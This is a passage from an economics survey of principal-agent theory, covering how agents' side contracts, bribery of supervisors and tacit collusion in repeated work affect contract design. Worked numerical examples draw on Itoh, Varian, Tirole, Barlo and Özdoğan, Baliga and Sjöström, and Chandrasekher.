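The principal can't combine the two methods, because relative pay hides joint shirking. Cooperating agents who receive the competitive contract gain only v(1 − ρ) from a unit of output, which is half the intended incentive when the correlation ρ is 0.5. The opposite mistake also halves the incentive, because agents who can't enforce an agreement but receive the cooperative contract each gain only v/2 from a unit of their own output. So the principal has to know whether the agents can enforce an agreement, as well as how closely their luck is correlated.

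### Agents who can share pay but cannot see effort

Itoh (1990), in *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing*, shows that the principal never benefits from side contracts between agents who can trade money but can't check each other's work. Such contracts can only insure the agents against bad results, which weakens their incentive to work.

In the example with independent luck, each agent receives 0.5 per unit of their own output and supplies 0.5 units of effort. The agents can lower their risk by each signing over part of their pay to the other. Their best choice is to sign over a third, leaving each with 1/3 per unit of their own output and 1/6 per unit of the partner's. They stop there because they know that more insurance would reduce both agents' effort further. This sharing still lowers effort from 0.5 to 0.33 and the principal's profit per agent from 0.25 to 0.17.

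A principal who expects the trade can raise the rate for output to 2/3 and lower the fixed wage, but then earns only 0.22, compared with 0.33 under full cooperation. The benefit of side contracts in this model therefore depends on the agents seeing each other's effort.

Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, gives a general argument for why insurance between agents hurts the principal. If agents insure each other only against outcomes that the principal also observes, the principal could have provided the same insurance in the original contract. It chose not to, so the insurance must leave it worse off. Designing a contract that leaves the agents nothing to trade adds a constraint to the principal's problem, which can't make the best contract cheaper.

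The conclusion reverses if the agents insure each other against events that the principal cannot see. Suppose each agent sometimes faces a large medical bill unrelated to the work. If the agents share these bills, each faces less risk and will accept the job for less pay. In Varian's model the principal keeps the whole gain, because it pays each agent just enough to stay. The argument holds only if the agents can tell misfortune from the results of shirking.

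### Itoh's general result

The final version of Itoh's paper, *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* (1993), proves that cooperation can be cheaper for the principal. The proof does not assume that pay is linear or that luck is normally distributed. It compares two minimization problems in which the principal looks for the lowest expected wage bill that produces a given pair of efforts.

Without side contracts, the principal's contract must ensure that neither agent can gain by changing their own effort and that each does at least as well as they could elsewhere. With side contracts, the chosen efforts must maximize the agents' total utility, and only that total has to match what they could get elsewhere. Pay must also be split so that an extra unit of money is worth the same to both agents after every result, which leaves them no further insurance to trade. The main theorem is that,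 under suitable assumptions, the principal can obtain any given pair of efforts more cheaply with side contracts.

A small example shows where the saving comes from. Two agents each succeed with probability 0.8 if they work and 0.4 if they shirk, independently of each other. An agent's utility is the square root of their pay, minus 1 if they work. Each could get a utility of 1 elsewhere.

To motivate an agent separately, the principal must make success worth 1/0.4 = 2.5 more utility than failure. The cheapest way is to pay 6.25 for success and nothing for failure, which costs 5 per agent on average. If the agents can enforce a joint agreement, the principal can pay each of them 6.25 when both succeed, about 1.56 when only one does and nothing when both fail. These payments give each agent a utility of 2.5, 1.25 or 0, which is the average of the two agents' utilities under separate contracts.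 The pair's total utility is therefore unchanged for every combination of results, so they still have enough incentive to work. But each agent's pay varies less, and the average cost per agent falls to 4.5.

The agreement is again essential, because an agent who shirks alone under this contract saves 1 in effort and loses only 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 in expected utility.

Itoh proves the result for agents whose work and luck are independent. It also holds for team production, where the principal sees only a combined output, if the agents are similar enough. In the linear model, the principal would have to pay each of two separate agents v per unit of the combined output, so each would bear the whole risk. Cooperating agents need only v/2 each, which cuts the total risk premium to a quarter, whatever the correlation.

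Similarity matters because the agents divide the work in the way that is least burdensome for them. A principal dealing with separate agents might prefer another division, such as asking less of a very risk-averse agent, but it can't impose one on agents who divide the work themselves.

Itoh also concludes that the principal doesn't need a supervisor to measure each agent's work separately if the cooperating agents are alike and their luck is independent, because the best contract then depends only on their combined output, as in the linear model above. Doing without a supervisor removes the risk that the supervisor will favour one agent or extract favours from both.

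### Why reports to the principal do not help

Since the agents see each other's effort, the principal could ask them about it. If they can't make side contracts, a reporting scheme like Ma's can reveal their effort, and the principal no longer has to tie pay to luck. In the example, it could pay each agent a flat 4, which gives a utility of 2, or 1 after the cost of effort. The principal pays each agent an average of 5 if it relies on separate bonuses, 4.5 if it relies on the agents' agreement and 4 if it can rely on honest reports.

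Side contracts thus look helpful or harmful depending on what the principal could do without them. Itoh acknowledges this and defends starting from 5. He argues that it is often hard to specify in a formal contract exactly what effort means, whereas agents who watch each other work can reach an informal understanding about it. That is plausible for many jobs, but less so for routine tasks that can be described exactly.

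With side contracts, the flat wage of 4 is no longer achievable, since the agents can again agree to shirk and not report it. Itoh concludes that no collusion-proof scheme with reports is better for the principal than leaving the agents to monitor each other.

Bisin and Guaitoli (2012), in *Information extraction and norms of mutual protection*, show that reporting can break down even if the agents never jointly decide to collude. In their model, each agent's effort affects both agents' results, and the principal offers full insurance backed by reports, with penalties and bets like those in the reporting game above. They then add a second contract that compensates agents who have been reported and punishes those who report a partner's low effort. When both contracts are on offer, there is an equilibrium in which every agent accepts both, shirks and reports that the partner worked hard.

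They see such contracts in the unwritten rules of police officers who cover for colleagues and students who won't tell on classmates. The punishment can be ostracism rather than a fine, which makes the arrangement hard for a principal to detect or ban. Bisin and Guaitoli show that the reporting contract fails, but not what would replace it, because they don't work out every equilibrium that can arise once side trades are possible.

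### Borrowers who vouch for each other

Varian's main example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent small sums to people whom ordinary banks found too costly to check. Borrowers formed groups of about five. Two members could borrow at first, two more if those loans went well, and then the fifth. A default put the whole group's credit at risk, so members had a reason to choose reliable partners, press them to repay and help them through bad times. Varian reports that the bank recovered 98% of its loans, compared with 30 to 40% for conventional lenders in the country. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to group lending, since the lenders may have served different kinds of borrowers.

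Side payments could undermine such a group. In Varian's model, every loan is 1, a good borrower turns it into V, and a bad borrower's project produces nothing. The bank interviews one applicant, chosen at random, and lends to the whole group if that person is good. Suppose V is 1.5, so a good borrower gains 0.5. A bad borrower asks to join a group of four good ones and offers each of them 0.25 out of the loan. If they agree, the bank has a 4/5 chance of interviewing a good member, so each good member expects 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.6. They take the bribe because this is more than the 0.5 they would gain without the newcomer.

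If the bank lends in sequence instead, there is an even chance that the bad borrower comes before a given member and defaults, in which case that member gets the bribe but no loan. Good members expect 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.4 from admitting the newcomer, so they refuse. When the bank lends to everyone at once, good borrowers turn down the bribe only if V is above 2. With sequential loans to a group of this size, V only has to be above 1.33, and in very large groups good borrowers turn down the bribe for almost any profitable project.

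Varian also asked whether a principal should prefer a monitor who makes good work easier or one who makes bad work more unpleasant. Cutting the cost of the desired action by a dollar helps the principal more than raising the cost of the alternative by a dollar. Both changes make shirking less attractive, but cutting the cost of the desired action also makes the agent willing to take the job for less pay.

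The advantage disappears if the agent already earns more than they need to accept the job. With the separate bonuses in the team project, each agent nets 0.06. A partner can lower the bonus needed from 0.2 to 0.15 by making either shirking 0.03 more unpleasant or working 0.03 less unpleasant. Once the penalty for shirking reaches 0.04, the bonus falls to 0.133, which just compensates the agent for the effort. Heavier penalties then save the principal nothing, but help with the work still lowers the bonus.

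Agents can also trade knowledge. In Varian's model, a principal that can't tell skilled agents from unskilled ones has to leave the skilled agents a surplus, so unskilled agents would pay to learn what the skilled ones know. But if everyone learns, the principal can offer one contract that takes the whole surplus, which leaves the agents worse off as a group even though each lesson is worth buying. Varian assumes that teaching costs almost nothing. If it is expensive, the principal may have to organize it.

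### Promises, swaps and false signals

These results assume that agents keep their promises. Itoh calls this assumption extreme, but no more extreme than the usual one that agents break every promise they have a reason to break. He suggests that a model of repeated work could cover the cases in between, where agents keep promises because of the prospect of future dealings rather than formal enforcement.

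The results also assume that the agents can earn the bonus only by doing the work as planned. In the team project, suppose again that agent 1 can do both jobs at a total cost of 0.14, with a 0.7 chance of success. With a total bonus of 0.267, the pair nets 0.047 if agent 1 does both jobs and nothing if they follow the plan, so agent 1 does both. The principal's expected share is then 0.51, less than the 0.54 it would get from separate bonuses and agents who make no agreements. A principal who foresees this can cut the total bonus to 0.2, let agent 1 do both jobs and keep an expected 0.56. Cooperation still helps the principal, but much less than in the original case, where its expected share was 0.66.

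False success signals are a greater danger. If the pair can fake success at a combined cost of F, faking is worthwhile whenever F is below the total bonus, which is 0.267 here, compared with 0.28 under the separate bonuses. The lower bonus therefore gives almost no protection. Agents who can enforce side payments can also fake success when only one of them bears the cost, because the other can compensate that agent.

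The linear model contains a similar trade-off. If two agents can inflate both measured outputs by one unit, the cooperative contract pays the pair an extra 2v, while the competitive contract pays only 2v(1 − ρ) more. Relative pay responds weakly when both outputs rise or fall together, so it does less to deter joint shirking but also gives the agents less reason to exaggerate together. The cut-off of 1/2 reflects only risk, so a principal who doubts the measurements may prefer competition even when the agents' luck is weakly correlated.

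## Designing contracts that leave no profitable side deal

A principal who expects side deals can try to write a contract under which the agents gain nothing from them. Much of the work on such contracts builds on *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), in which a supervisor watches an agent for the principal. The supervisor does no productive work but knows more than the principal about what the agent did, and can accept payment from the agent for not reporting it.

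### The price of honest evidence

In one of Tirole's examples, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's pieces and tells the principal how many are faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the engineer and the worker can't trade favours, a fixed wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the report. If they can trade favours, they choose whichever report pays them the most in total, regardless of how many pieces are faulty. The principal then learns nothing from the report, so the engineer is not worth hiring.

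Tirole notes an exception when the supervisor is risk-neutral and the project's result is money. The supervisor can then take over the whole project for a fixed sum, and would lose money by protecting a lazy worker.

Supervisors are more useful when their evidence is hard, meaning that they can hide it but not forge it. Suppose working costs an agent 6, and the supervisor finds proof of shirking half the time when the agent shirks and never when the agent works. The principal pays the agent 12, or nothing if the supervisor produces proof. Working then yields 12 − 6 = 6 and shirking also yields 6 on average, so the agent is willing to work.

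An agent caught shirking would pay up to 12 to keep the proof hidden. Call this stake Δ. A bribe is often worth less to the supervisor than it costs the agent, because the two must keep it secret or pay in favours rather than money. If only a fraction k of each bribe reaches the supervisor, the most the agent can offer is worth kΔ. The supervisor therefore hands over the proof if

*reward for evidence ≥ kΔ*

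With k = 0.8, the supervisor's reward must be at least 9.6. If it were only 5, an agent caught shirking could pay a bribe of 6.25, which is worth 5 to the supervisor, and keep 5.75. Shirking would then yield about 8.9 on average, and the agent would stop working.

Tirole's 1992 version of the model takes the losses in bribery as given. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives them from the supervisor's dislike of risk and finds that they vary with the amount at stake, so a constant k is a simplification. The principal can also try to lower k. Tirole argues that long relationships make hidden favours easier to enforce, and suggests that this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

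In the example, the principal never pays the reward of 9.6, because the agent works and the supervisor finds no proof. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that collusion adds no cost for the principal when a supervisor monitors hidden effort and has hard evidence.

The supervisor's reward does cost the principal money when the evidence concerns something the agent can't change. Suppose a principal pays 10 extra for difficult jobs, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof that a job was easy. Each proof saves the principal 10, but the supervisor needs a reward of 8 to hand it over, so the principal gains 2. If k were 1, the reward would have to be 10 and the principal would gain nothing.

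The bribe condition also assumes that the agent approaches the supervisor only after the supervisor has found proof. If the two can make an enforceable agreement before the work begins, the supervisor can promise to hide any proof while the agent shirks. Together they then get 12, compared with 6 if the agent works. The supervisor's reward doesn't stop them, because the supervisor has promised not to claim it.

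Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) study a related deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In their model the supervisor looks for evidence of the agent's productivity, and the principal prevents the deal by widening the gap between the supervisor's pay for reporting evidence and for reporting none. The principal can ignore the problem if monitoring is cheap and likely to find evidence.

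Sometimes the principal can avoid these deals by paying for proof of work instead of punishing proof of shirking. Suppose the supervisor finds proof of work half the time if the agent works, and never if the agent shirks. The principal pays the agent 12 if there is proof and nothing otherwise. The agent then expects 6 from working, which just covers the cost of effort. An agent who shirks has no proof to show, so they gain nothing by bribing the supervisor to stay silent.

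### The collusion-proofness principle

According to the collusion-proofness principle, whatever a principal can achieve with a contract that leads to a side contract, it can also achieve with one that doesn't. The principal therefore doesn't need to let a side contract go ahead and adjust the main contract to allow for it.

The proof works by copying the side contract into the principal's own contract. Suppose the agents respond to a contract with the best side contract they can find, which leaves them with certain actions and final payments. The principal can offer a second contract that asks for those actions and makes those payments directly. If the agents could still gain from a side contract, they could have added its terms to their side contract under the first offer, so the one they chose would not have been the best available.

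In the example with the reward of 5, an agent caught shirking pays a bribe of 6.25. The principal pays 12, of which the agent keeps 5.75, the supervisor gets 5 and 1.25 is lost. The principal could instead offer 5.75 to the agent and 5 to the supervisor whenever the supervisor produces the proof. The agent's stake then falls to 12 − 5.75 = 6.25, so the reward of 5 equals kΔ and no bribe is worthwhile. The agent and the supervisor are as well off as before, and the principal saves 1.25.

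The principle fails if the principal can't make the payments the agents would make to each other. In the team project, a total bonus of 0.267 is enough for agents who see each other's effort, because each can make the other pay for shirking. The principal doesn't know who shirked, so it can't copy that agreement and has to leave it in place.

It also fails if the principal doesn't know which supervisors are corrupt. Suppose a share h of supervisors would never take a bribe. In the example with easy and difficult jobs, the principal can offer every supervisor 8 for proof and save 2 each time. If it offers nothing, only the honest supervisors hand over their proof, and it saves 10h on average. Tolerating bribery therefore saves more if h is above 0.2 (in general, above 1 − k), because the reward also goes to honest supervisors, who would hand over their proof without it.

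### Paying the team as a whole

When both agents do productive work, the principal has to rule out every profitable change in their efforts, as well as the hiding of evidence. In *The Optimality of Team Contracts*, Barlo and Özdoğan (2013) test contracts using the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. A contract is in the core if no group of agents has a feasible side contract that makes every member better off.

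Their main example has a project whose return is normally distributed. Agent 1 can raise the average return from 5 to 10 at a cost of 1. Agent 2 can cut the variance from 2 to 1 at a cost of 0.35. Each agent gets a fixed wage and a share γ of the return, and both dislike risk equally, with a risk aversion of 10. An agent's payoff is therefore

*γ × average return + fixed wage − 5γ² × variance − cost of effort*

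The principal doesn't mind risk. The agents could get payoffs of 1 and 0.5 elsewhere.

If the principal gives each agent a separate incentive, the best plan is for only agent 1 to make the effort. Agent 1 needs a share of 0.2, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. Agent 2 gets the same share, because the agents would otherwise trade until they had divided the risk equally. The principal's payoff is 6.70.

This contract leaves room for a side deal. If agent 2 makes the effort to reduce the variance, each agent bears 0.2 less risk cost. The effort costs agent 2 0.35, so agent 2 wouldn't make it for its own gain of 0.2, but the two agents together gain 0.4. Agent 1 can pay agent 2 0.195 to make the effort, which leaves agent 1 better off by 0.005 and agent 2 by 0.045. This deal doesn't hurt the principal, who cares only about the average return. But if agent 2's effort also lowered the average from 10 to 9.98,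 the agents would still make the deal and the principal would lose 0.012.

To rule out such deals, the contract must meet the total-payoff condition from the start of the report, applied to the pair and with an allowance for risk. But Barlo and Özdoğan assume that agents can observe and enforce each other's effort, so the contract doesn't also have to make each agent prefer the plan when acting alone. The principal can therefore use smaller shares.

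The principal can get the same result by offering the team a single payment and letting the agents divide it. With a total share of 0.2, the pair gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 from agent 1's effort, which just covers the cost. Each agent now holds a share of only 0.1, so reducing the variance would save the pair 0.1, which no longer covers its cost of 0.35. The principal's payoff rises to 7.30.

| Contract | Who makes the effort | Share for each agent | Principal's payoff |
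|---|---|---|---|
| Separate incentives | Agent 1 | 0.20 | 6.70 |
| Strongly collusion-proof | Both | 0.26 | 6.45 |
| Team contract | Agent 1 | 0.10 | 7.30 |

The strongly collusion-proof contract in the table meets a stricter standard, under which neither agent would prefer any joint change of effort even before side payments. To meet it, the principal must raise both shares until agent 2 reduces the variance without a bribe.

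Barlo and Özdoğan prove that the set of team contracts and the set of collusion-proof contracts are the same in their model. The two sets could differ in general, because agents who have already accepted separate offers can fall back on those offers when they bargain, while members of a team can fall back only on what they could earn elsewhere. In this model, the principal sets the fixed wages so that the two fallbacks are equally good.

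The team contract depends heavily on the agents' ability to enforce their agreement. Agent 1's share of the gain from effort is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which doesn't cover the effort cost of 1. If agent 1 accepted the contract and then shirked, the principal would get 3.30 instead of 7.30.

In *Team Beats Collusion* (2012), an earlier version of the article, Barlo and Özdoğan claimed that the principal could always use only team contracts without loss. The 2013 version adds two conditions. More effort by either agent must never lower the average return or raise its variance, and the best separate contract must require the efforts that give the highest average and lowest variance. Under these conditions, each agent loses at least as much when both reduce their effort as when it does so alone, as in the team project.

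They also give an example in which separate incentives do better, with a payoff of 27.339 compared with 27.320 for the best team contract. If either agent slackens alone, the average return falls from 31 to 30 or 29. If both slacken, the average stays at 31 but the variance rises from 0.5 to 1.1. The pair saves 0.80 in effort, so a team contract needs larger shares to make the extra risk outweigh that saving. A principal who deals with each agent separately can use smaller shares, but only if the agents don't make side contracts. With the shares in the best separate contract, the extra risk from slackening together would lower the agents' payoff by about 0.73, so they would gain about 0.07 overall. The advantage of separate incentives is therefore very small, and it disappears when the agents can collude.

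### Contracting through one agent

The principal can contract with one agent and let that agent hire the other, instead of paying a team. Baliga and Sjöström studied this kind of delegation in 1998, in a setting that limits how much either the main contract or a side contract can take from an agent.

The principal gives up less by delegating than it might seem. Tirole shows that if the supervisor and the agent can make hidden payments to each other, it makes no difference whether the principal pays the agent directly or through the supervisor, because the supervisor and the agent can undo any division of the money that the principal chooses.

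In the team project, suppose agent 1 hires agent 2 and can see whether agent 2 works. A total bonus of 0.267 is again enough. Agent 1 pays 0.12 to agent 2 for working and keeps the bonus. Agent 1's own work raises its expected bonus by 0.6 × 0.267 = 0.16, more than the 0.12 that working costs, so nobody has to watch agent 1. This is an advantage over an equal split, which required each agent to hold the other to the agreement. But agent 1 must be able to pay the 0.12 even if the project fails.

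If agent 1 can't see agent 2's effort, agent 1 has to promise agent 2 a bonus of 0.2 for success and needs another 0.2 to keep working. The total is then 0.4, the same as when the principal pays both agents directly.

Delegation makes one joint deviation easier, because agent 1 can do both jobs by not hiring agent 2, whereas under separate contracts the two had to agree a side payment first. Suppose again that agent 1 can do both jobs at a cost of 0.14, with a 0.7 chance of success. With a bonus of 0.4, agent 1 nets 0.14 by doing everything and 0.06 by hiring agent 2. Tirole cites evidence that US defence contractors were seldom free to choose their subcontractors, although he notes that the restrictions may have had other purposes.

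### An outsider whom nobody can safely bribe

A team that relies on an outside budget breaker has to prevent the outsider from bribing a member to shirk. Baliga and Sjöström's 2009 contract does this by giving the outsider an incentive to betray any member who takes the bribe.

Suppose two agents produce 20 if both work and 12 if one shirks, and working costs each agent 6. Each agent gets 10 if output is 20 and nothing otherwise, so each nets 4 if both work. If one shirks, an outsider collects the 12. The outsider could bribe agent 1 to shirk by paying 5, which is more than the 4 agent 1 would net by working, and keep the remaining 7.

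Baliga and Sjöström add a secret message from the outsider. If output falls short, the outsider can name one of the agents, who then pays a fine of 2F, split equally between the other agent and the outsider. If F is 10, an outsider who has paid agent 1 the bribe of 5 can name agent 1 and get 12 + 10 − 5 = 17 instead of 7. Agent 1 would be left with 5 − 20 = −15, and so refuses the bribe.

A larger bribe doesn't help if F is at least 8, because agent 1 needs more than 4 + 2F to come out ahead after the fine and the outsider can't pay more than 12 + F.

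The two would like to agree that the outsider will stay silent, but they can't easily enforce such an agreement. The main contract keeps the outsider's message and the payments that follow secret, so whoever enforces the side contract can see the output but not these. Asking the two what happened doesn't help, because by then the fine is in the past and a further dollar is worth the same to each of them whether or not the outsider named agent 1. They may therefore give the same answers in both cases, so agent 1 can't count on any compensation.

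Baliga and Sjöström defend the secrecy by arguing that side contracts are hard to stop only because the principal can't see them, so the main contract should be able to hide its messages and payments too. That is reasonable for cash and private conversations, but a reliable record of payments would let the agent prove the betrayal and claim compensation.

The same idea applies to an architect and a builder, who know the quality of each other's work when nobody else does. Both report what they know, and both pay a fine to an outsider if their reports differ. The outsider would therefore like to pay the builder to contradict the architect, with the two of them sharing the fines. To keep the reports hidden, the contract always orders the architect and builder not to trade, and they then renegotiate. An outsider who has collected the fines can therefore deny receiving them, which leaves the builder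 no way to claim a share.

These contracts work only if agents can pay large fines. In the example, the fine has to be at least 16, although an agent earns only 10. If the principal can take no more than an agent's pay, agent 1 keeps the bribe of 5, which is more than the 4 he would get from working. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that limited liability makes their result harder to achieve.

The result also depends on what the agents expect. A side contract can have another equilibrium in which both sides tell the truth about the message and the bribe works. Baliga and Sjöström show that no side contract can guarantee this equilibrium, so an agent who expects betrayal has good reason to refuse the side contract. To rule out all bad equilibria, they add an opening stage in which the parties announce numbers and the highest positive number wins a payment. This stage works in theory, but it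 resembles the complicated mechanisms that Glover found hard to relate to real institutions.

### Reports in a long relationship

Agents who work together indefinitely can punish informers without an enforceable side contract. *Unraveling in a repeated moral hazard model with multiple agents* (Chandrasekher, 2015) studies a principal who sees only joint output and asks the agents to report on each other every period.

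For a single period, he adapts Ma's reporting scheme, giving any agent who accuses a colleague of shirking a bet on low output. This prevents collusion as long as the agents can't make side payments.

Repeating the same contract indefinitely doesn't prevent collusion. The agents can all shirk and vouch for each other until someone deviates, after which everyone shirks and reports honestly. Suppose output is low with probability 0.2 if everyone works and 0.5 if everyone shirks, and an agent can't lose more than 1 on the bet. The bet can pay at most 4 for low output, because otherwise agents would gain by accusing colleagues who had worked. An honest accusation is worth at most 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If collusion is worth 1 per period to each agent, and each values a payoff next period at 0.9 of the same payoff today, future collusion is worth 9 to each of them, so they stay silent.

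Chandrasekher adds audits of output, which the agents can't influence by lying about each other. The principal divides time into review phases and compares the output in each phase with what it would expect from hard work. If the difference is too large, every agent gets slightly less than the outside wage in all later periods. Otherwise, a new, longer phase begins.

The audits also make the reports effective again. Agents who collude too often can tell before a phase ends that they will fail, and from then on they know their collusion cannot continue past that phase. In the last period when they could collude, each does better by reporting the others, so the agreement unravels back to the moment when failure became certain.

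Early phases are short, so agents gain little by colluding in them compared with the permanent punishment they risk. Later phases offer more to gain, but the longer record makes the audit more accurate. Some collusion can still escape detection by luck. Chandrasekher proves that as the principal and the agents become more patient, both sides' payoffs in every equilibrium approach what they would get from honest work. The contract doesn't have to be adjusted to how patient they are.

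The contract's main drawback is how long it takes. In the proof, phase n consists of n batches of n⁴ periods each, and the audit allows a deviation of just under 1/√n in each batch. To detect complete shirking in the example above, where the chance of low output rises by 0.3, n must be at least 12, so each batch must last at least 20,736 periods. The contract can start at a later phase, but the batches still have to be this long. Chandrasekher chose these formulas to prove a result about very patient agents. A practical scheme would need much shorter reviews and would have to accept more errors.

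A run of bad luck can lead the principal to punish honest agents permanently. The principal must carry out that punishment even when both sides would prefer to start again, since the model rules out renegotiation. A small participation fee in every period discourages the agents from settling into an equilibrium where they all shirk and admit it.

### Deals that fail and bribes that supervisors demand

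Side deals can also fail because the agents know too little about each other. Suppose a deal is worth 5 to agent 1, and agent 2's cost of taking part is either 2 or 4, with equal probability. Only agent 2 knows which. If agent 1 offers 4, agent 2 always accepts and agent 1 gains 1. If agent 1 offers 2, agent 2 accepts only half the time, but agent 1 then gains 3, for an average of 1.5. Agent 1 therefore offers 2, and half of the profitable deals don't happen.

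According to Baliga and Sjöström, Laffont and Martimort's papers of 1997 and 2000 require side contracts, like the main contract, to give agents a reason to reveal their private information truthfully. The principal then has to remove only the gains from collusion that the agents can find a way to share. This protection is weaker among agents who know each other well, who can also enforce a side deal most easily.

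Extortion is the opposite problem, in which the supervisor demands money from an agent who has done nothing wrong. In the first example above, the principal offered the supervisor 9.6 for proof of shirking. If the supervisor can forge that proof, they can threaten an honest agent who has 12 at stake. The agent then loses all or nearly all of the 12 whether or not they worked, so they have no reason to spend 6 on working. Lowering the reward makes forgery less attractive, but it also makes it cheaper for a shirking agent to bribe the supervisor to suppress genuine proof. The principal therefore can't solve both problems by adjusting the reward, and needs some way to check the evidence.

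Paying the agent for proof of work doesn't prevent extortion either. A supervisor on a fixed wage can threaten to withhold the proof unless the agent hands over half of the 12. The agent expects 0.5 × 6 = 3 from work that costs 6, and so shirks. A small reward to the supervisor for producing proof helps, because the supervisor would lose it by carrying out the threat. A supervisor who deals with many agents might still accept that loss to show the others that the threat is serious.

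## Repeated work and collusion without an enforceable agreement

Agents who interact repeatedly can sustain a side deal without a contract or a court, because each can punish a partner who breaks it by refusing to cooperate from then on. Collusion that rests only on what each agent expects the other to do next is called tacit collusion. Most of the models above assume that side contracts are enforceable, often as a stand-in for repeated interaction. Tirole, whom Glover quotes, thought it better to model the repetition directly when repetition enforces the deal, because the model then shows what makes collusion succeed or fail.

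### How the next round enforces the deal

In the tournament with a prize of 11, two agents who both shirk get 6 each per round. An agent who betrays the other by working gets 7. If both work from then on, each gets 2 per round. The betrayer therefore gains 1 once and loses 4 in every later round.

How the agents weigh the two depends on their discount factor δ, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is close to 1 for patient agents and 0 for agents who care only about the present. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1/(1 − δ), so joint shirking holds if

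*6/(1 − δ) ≥ 7 + 2δ/(1 − δ)*

which simplifies to

*δ ≥ (7 − 6)/(7 − 2) = 0.2*

Agents can therefore keep the deal if they value the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. The threat that supports the deal is credible because working is each agent's best choice in any single round.

The calculation shows that joint shirking can last, but not that the agents will arrive at it, because it is also an equilibrium for both agents to work in every round regardless of what happened before.

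### Larger prizes, shorter jobs and hidden betrayals

Raising the prize makes betrayal more tempting. An agent who wins a prize of W alone nets W − 4, so joint shirking requires a discount factor of at least (W − 10)/(W − 6). With a prize of 26, the threshold is 0.8 instead of 0.2.

But the agents can also take turns winning. One works and collects the prize while the other shirks and gets nothing, and they switch roles in the next round. In a single round, this arrangement needed a side payment of 3.5. Here the next prize compensates the loser. The loser could work instead and get 2, but both would then work in every later round and get 2 each time. Waiting for the next prize is better if δ is at least 2/(W − 6).

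| Prize | Lowest δ for joint shirking | Lowest δ for taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 26 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

So a larger prize makes one kind of collusion harder and the other easier. Whatever prize the principal chooses, agents with a discount factor of at least one third can sustain at least one of them. Taking turns shows up in the outcomes because the winners alternate, whereas joint shirking produces the same ties as honest work.

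The principal could also separate the agents. If they meet again only with some probability, that probability multiplies their discount factor. With a prize of 11 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agents can sustain joint shirking as long as the chance of another round together is at least 22%. To prevent this, the principal would have to break up more than three quarters of pairs after every round.

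A known final round is more effective at preventing collusion. Both agents work in that round because neither can be punished later for breaking the deal. They therefore have no reason to keep the deal in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round, as in Hammond and Miller's argument about the outsider's last year. This argument fails with a prize of 6, because it is then an equilibrium for both agents to shirk even in the last round.

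In this tournament a betrayal always shows, and keeping the ranking secret would not hide it, because the betrayed agent's pay drops from 6 to 0. If each agent's output also depended on luck of its own, an agent who lost might not know why. Suppose a betrayal triggers permanent punishment with probability d, and bad luck triggers it with probability f in a round when both kept the deal. With a prize of 11, joint shirking then requires

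*δ ≥ 1/(1 + 4d − 5f)*

If the agents catch half of all betrayals and never punish by mistake, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.33. If they also punish by mistake in a fifth of all rounds, it rises to 0.5. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* derives a general bound on how strong the players' incentives can be, given their patience, the precision of their monitoring and how much their payoffs vary.

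### A second period that disciplines the first

The same threats can also help the principal. *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (Arya, Fellingham and Glover, 1997) showed that a team that repeats a task may need only a small bonus, because its members give each other part of the incentive.

Glover illustrates this with two managers who produce one joint result in each of two periods. Working costs a manager 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.4 if one does and 0.3 if neither does.

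The second period is the last, so each manager needs a bonus of 1/(0.8 − 0.4) = 2.5 for success. With that bonus, both managers working is an equilibrium with a payoff of 1 each, but so is both shirking, with a payoff of 0.75 each.

In the first period the principal can offer a bonus as low as 2, at which the pair does as well by working as by shirking. A manager who shirks alone gets 0.8 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.2, but loses 0.25 if the other responds by shirking in the second period. Both therefore work in both periods, and the principal pays each manager 3.6 on average instead of 4. The principal needs a second equilibrium, in which both managers shirk in the second period, to make this response credible. Contract designers in the 1980s tried to remove such equilibria.

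The threat of punishment is weak because a manager who carries it out also loses 0.25. After a betrayal, both managers would do better to ignore it and work, and a manager who expects to be forgiven has no reason to avoid betraying the other. Glover acknowledges the problem but notes that punishments in many repeated games have the same flaw.

The problem disappears if one worker is almost as good as two. Suppose the project succeeds with probability 0.7 when only one manager works. The second-period bonus must then be 10, which makes it an equilibrium for one manager to work while the other shirks. A manager whose partner shirked in the first period can shirk in the second and still get 7, while the partner works alone and gets 6 instead of 7. That loss of 1 outweighs the 0.8 the partner gained by shirking in the first period, and the manager who punishes loses nothing. Total expected pay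 per manager falls from 16 to 9.6.

In this model, bonuses are higher in the last period than in the first. Gibbons and Murphy found in 1992 that managers near retirement have the strongest contractual incentives, which fits this prediction. But they attributed the pattern to fading career concerns, so it does not show that colleagues had been policing each other earlier.

### Joint pay against relative pay

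*Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) studies agents who work together indefinitely but produce separate results. The agents see each other's effort, while the principal sees only the results and sets one contract for all rounds. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) restates the model with risk-neutral agents whose pay can't be negative.

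An agent who works incurs a cost c and succeeds with probability p, while an agent who shirks succeeds with probability q. Shared luck adds γ to the probability that both agents succeed and to the probability that both fail, and subtracts γ from the probability of each outcome in which only one succeeds.

Under relative pay, an agent earns a bonus only if it succeeds and the other agent fails. The bonus must be c/[(p − q)(1 − p)]. Repetition does not lower it, because the worst punishment a partner can impose on a shirker is to work, which the partner is already doing.

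Under joint pay, an agent earns a bonus w only if both succeed, so a partner can punish a shirker by shirking too. Both agents work if the payoff from doing so is at least as large as the payoff from shirking alone for one round and together ever after:

*(p² + γ)w − c ≥ (1 − δ)(pq + γ)w + δ(q² + γ)w*

The smallest bonus that satisfies this is

*w = c/[(p − q)(p + δq)]*

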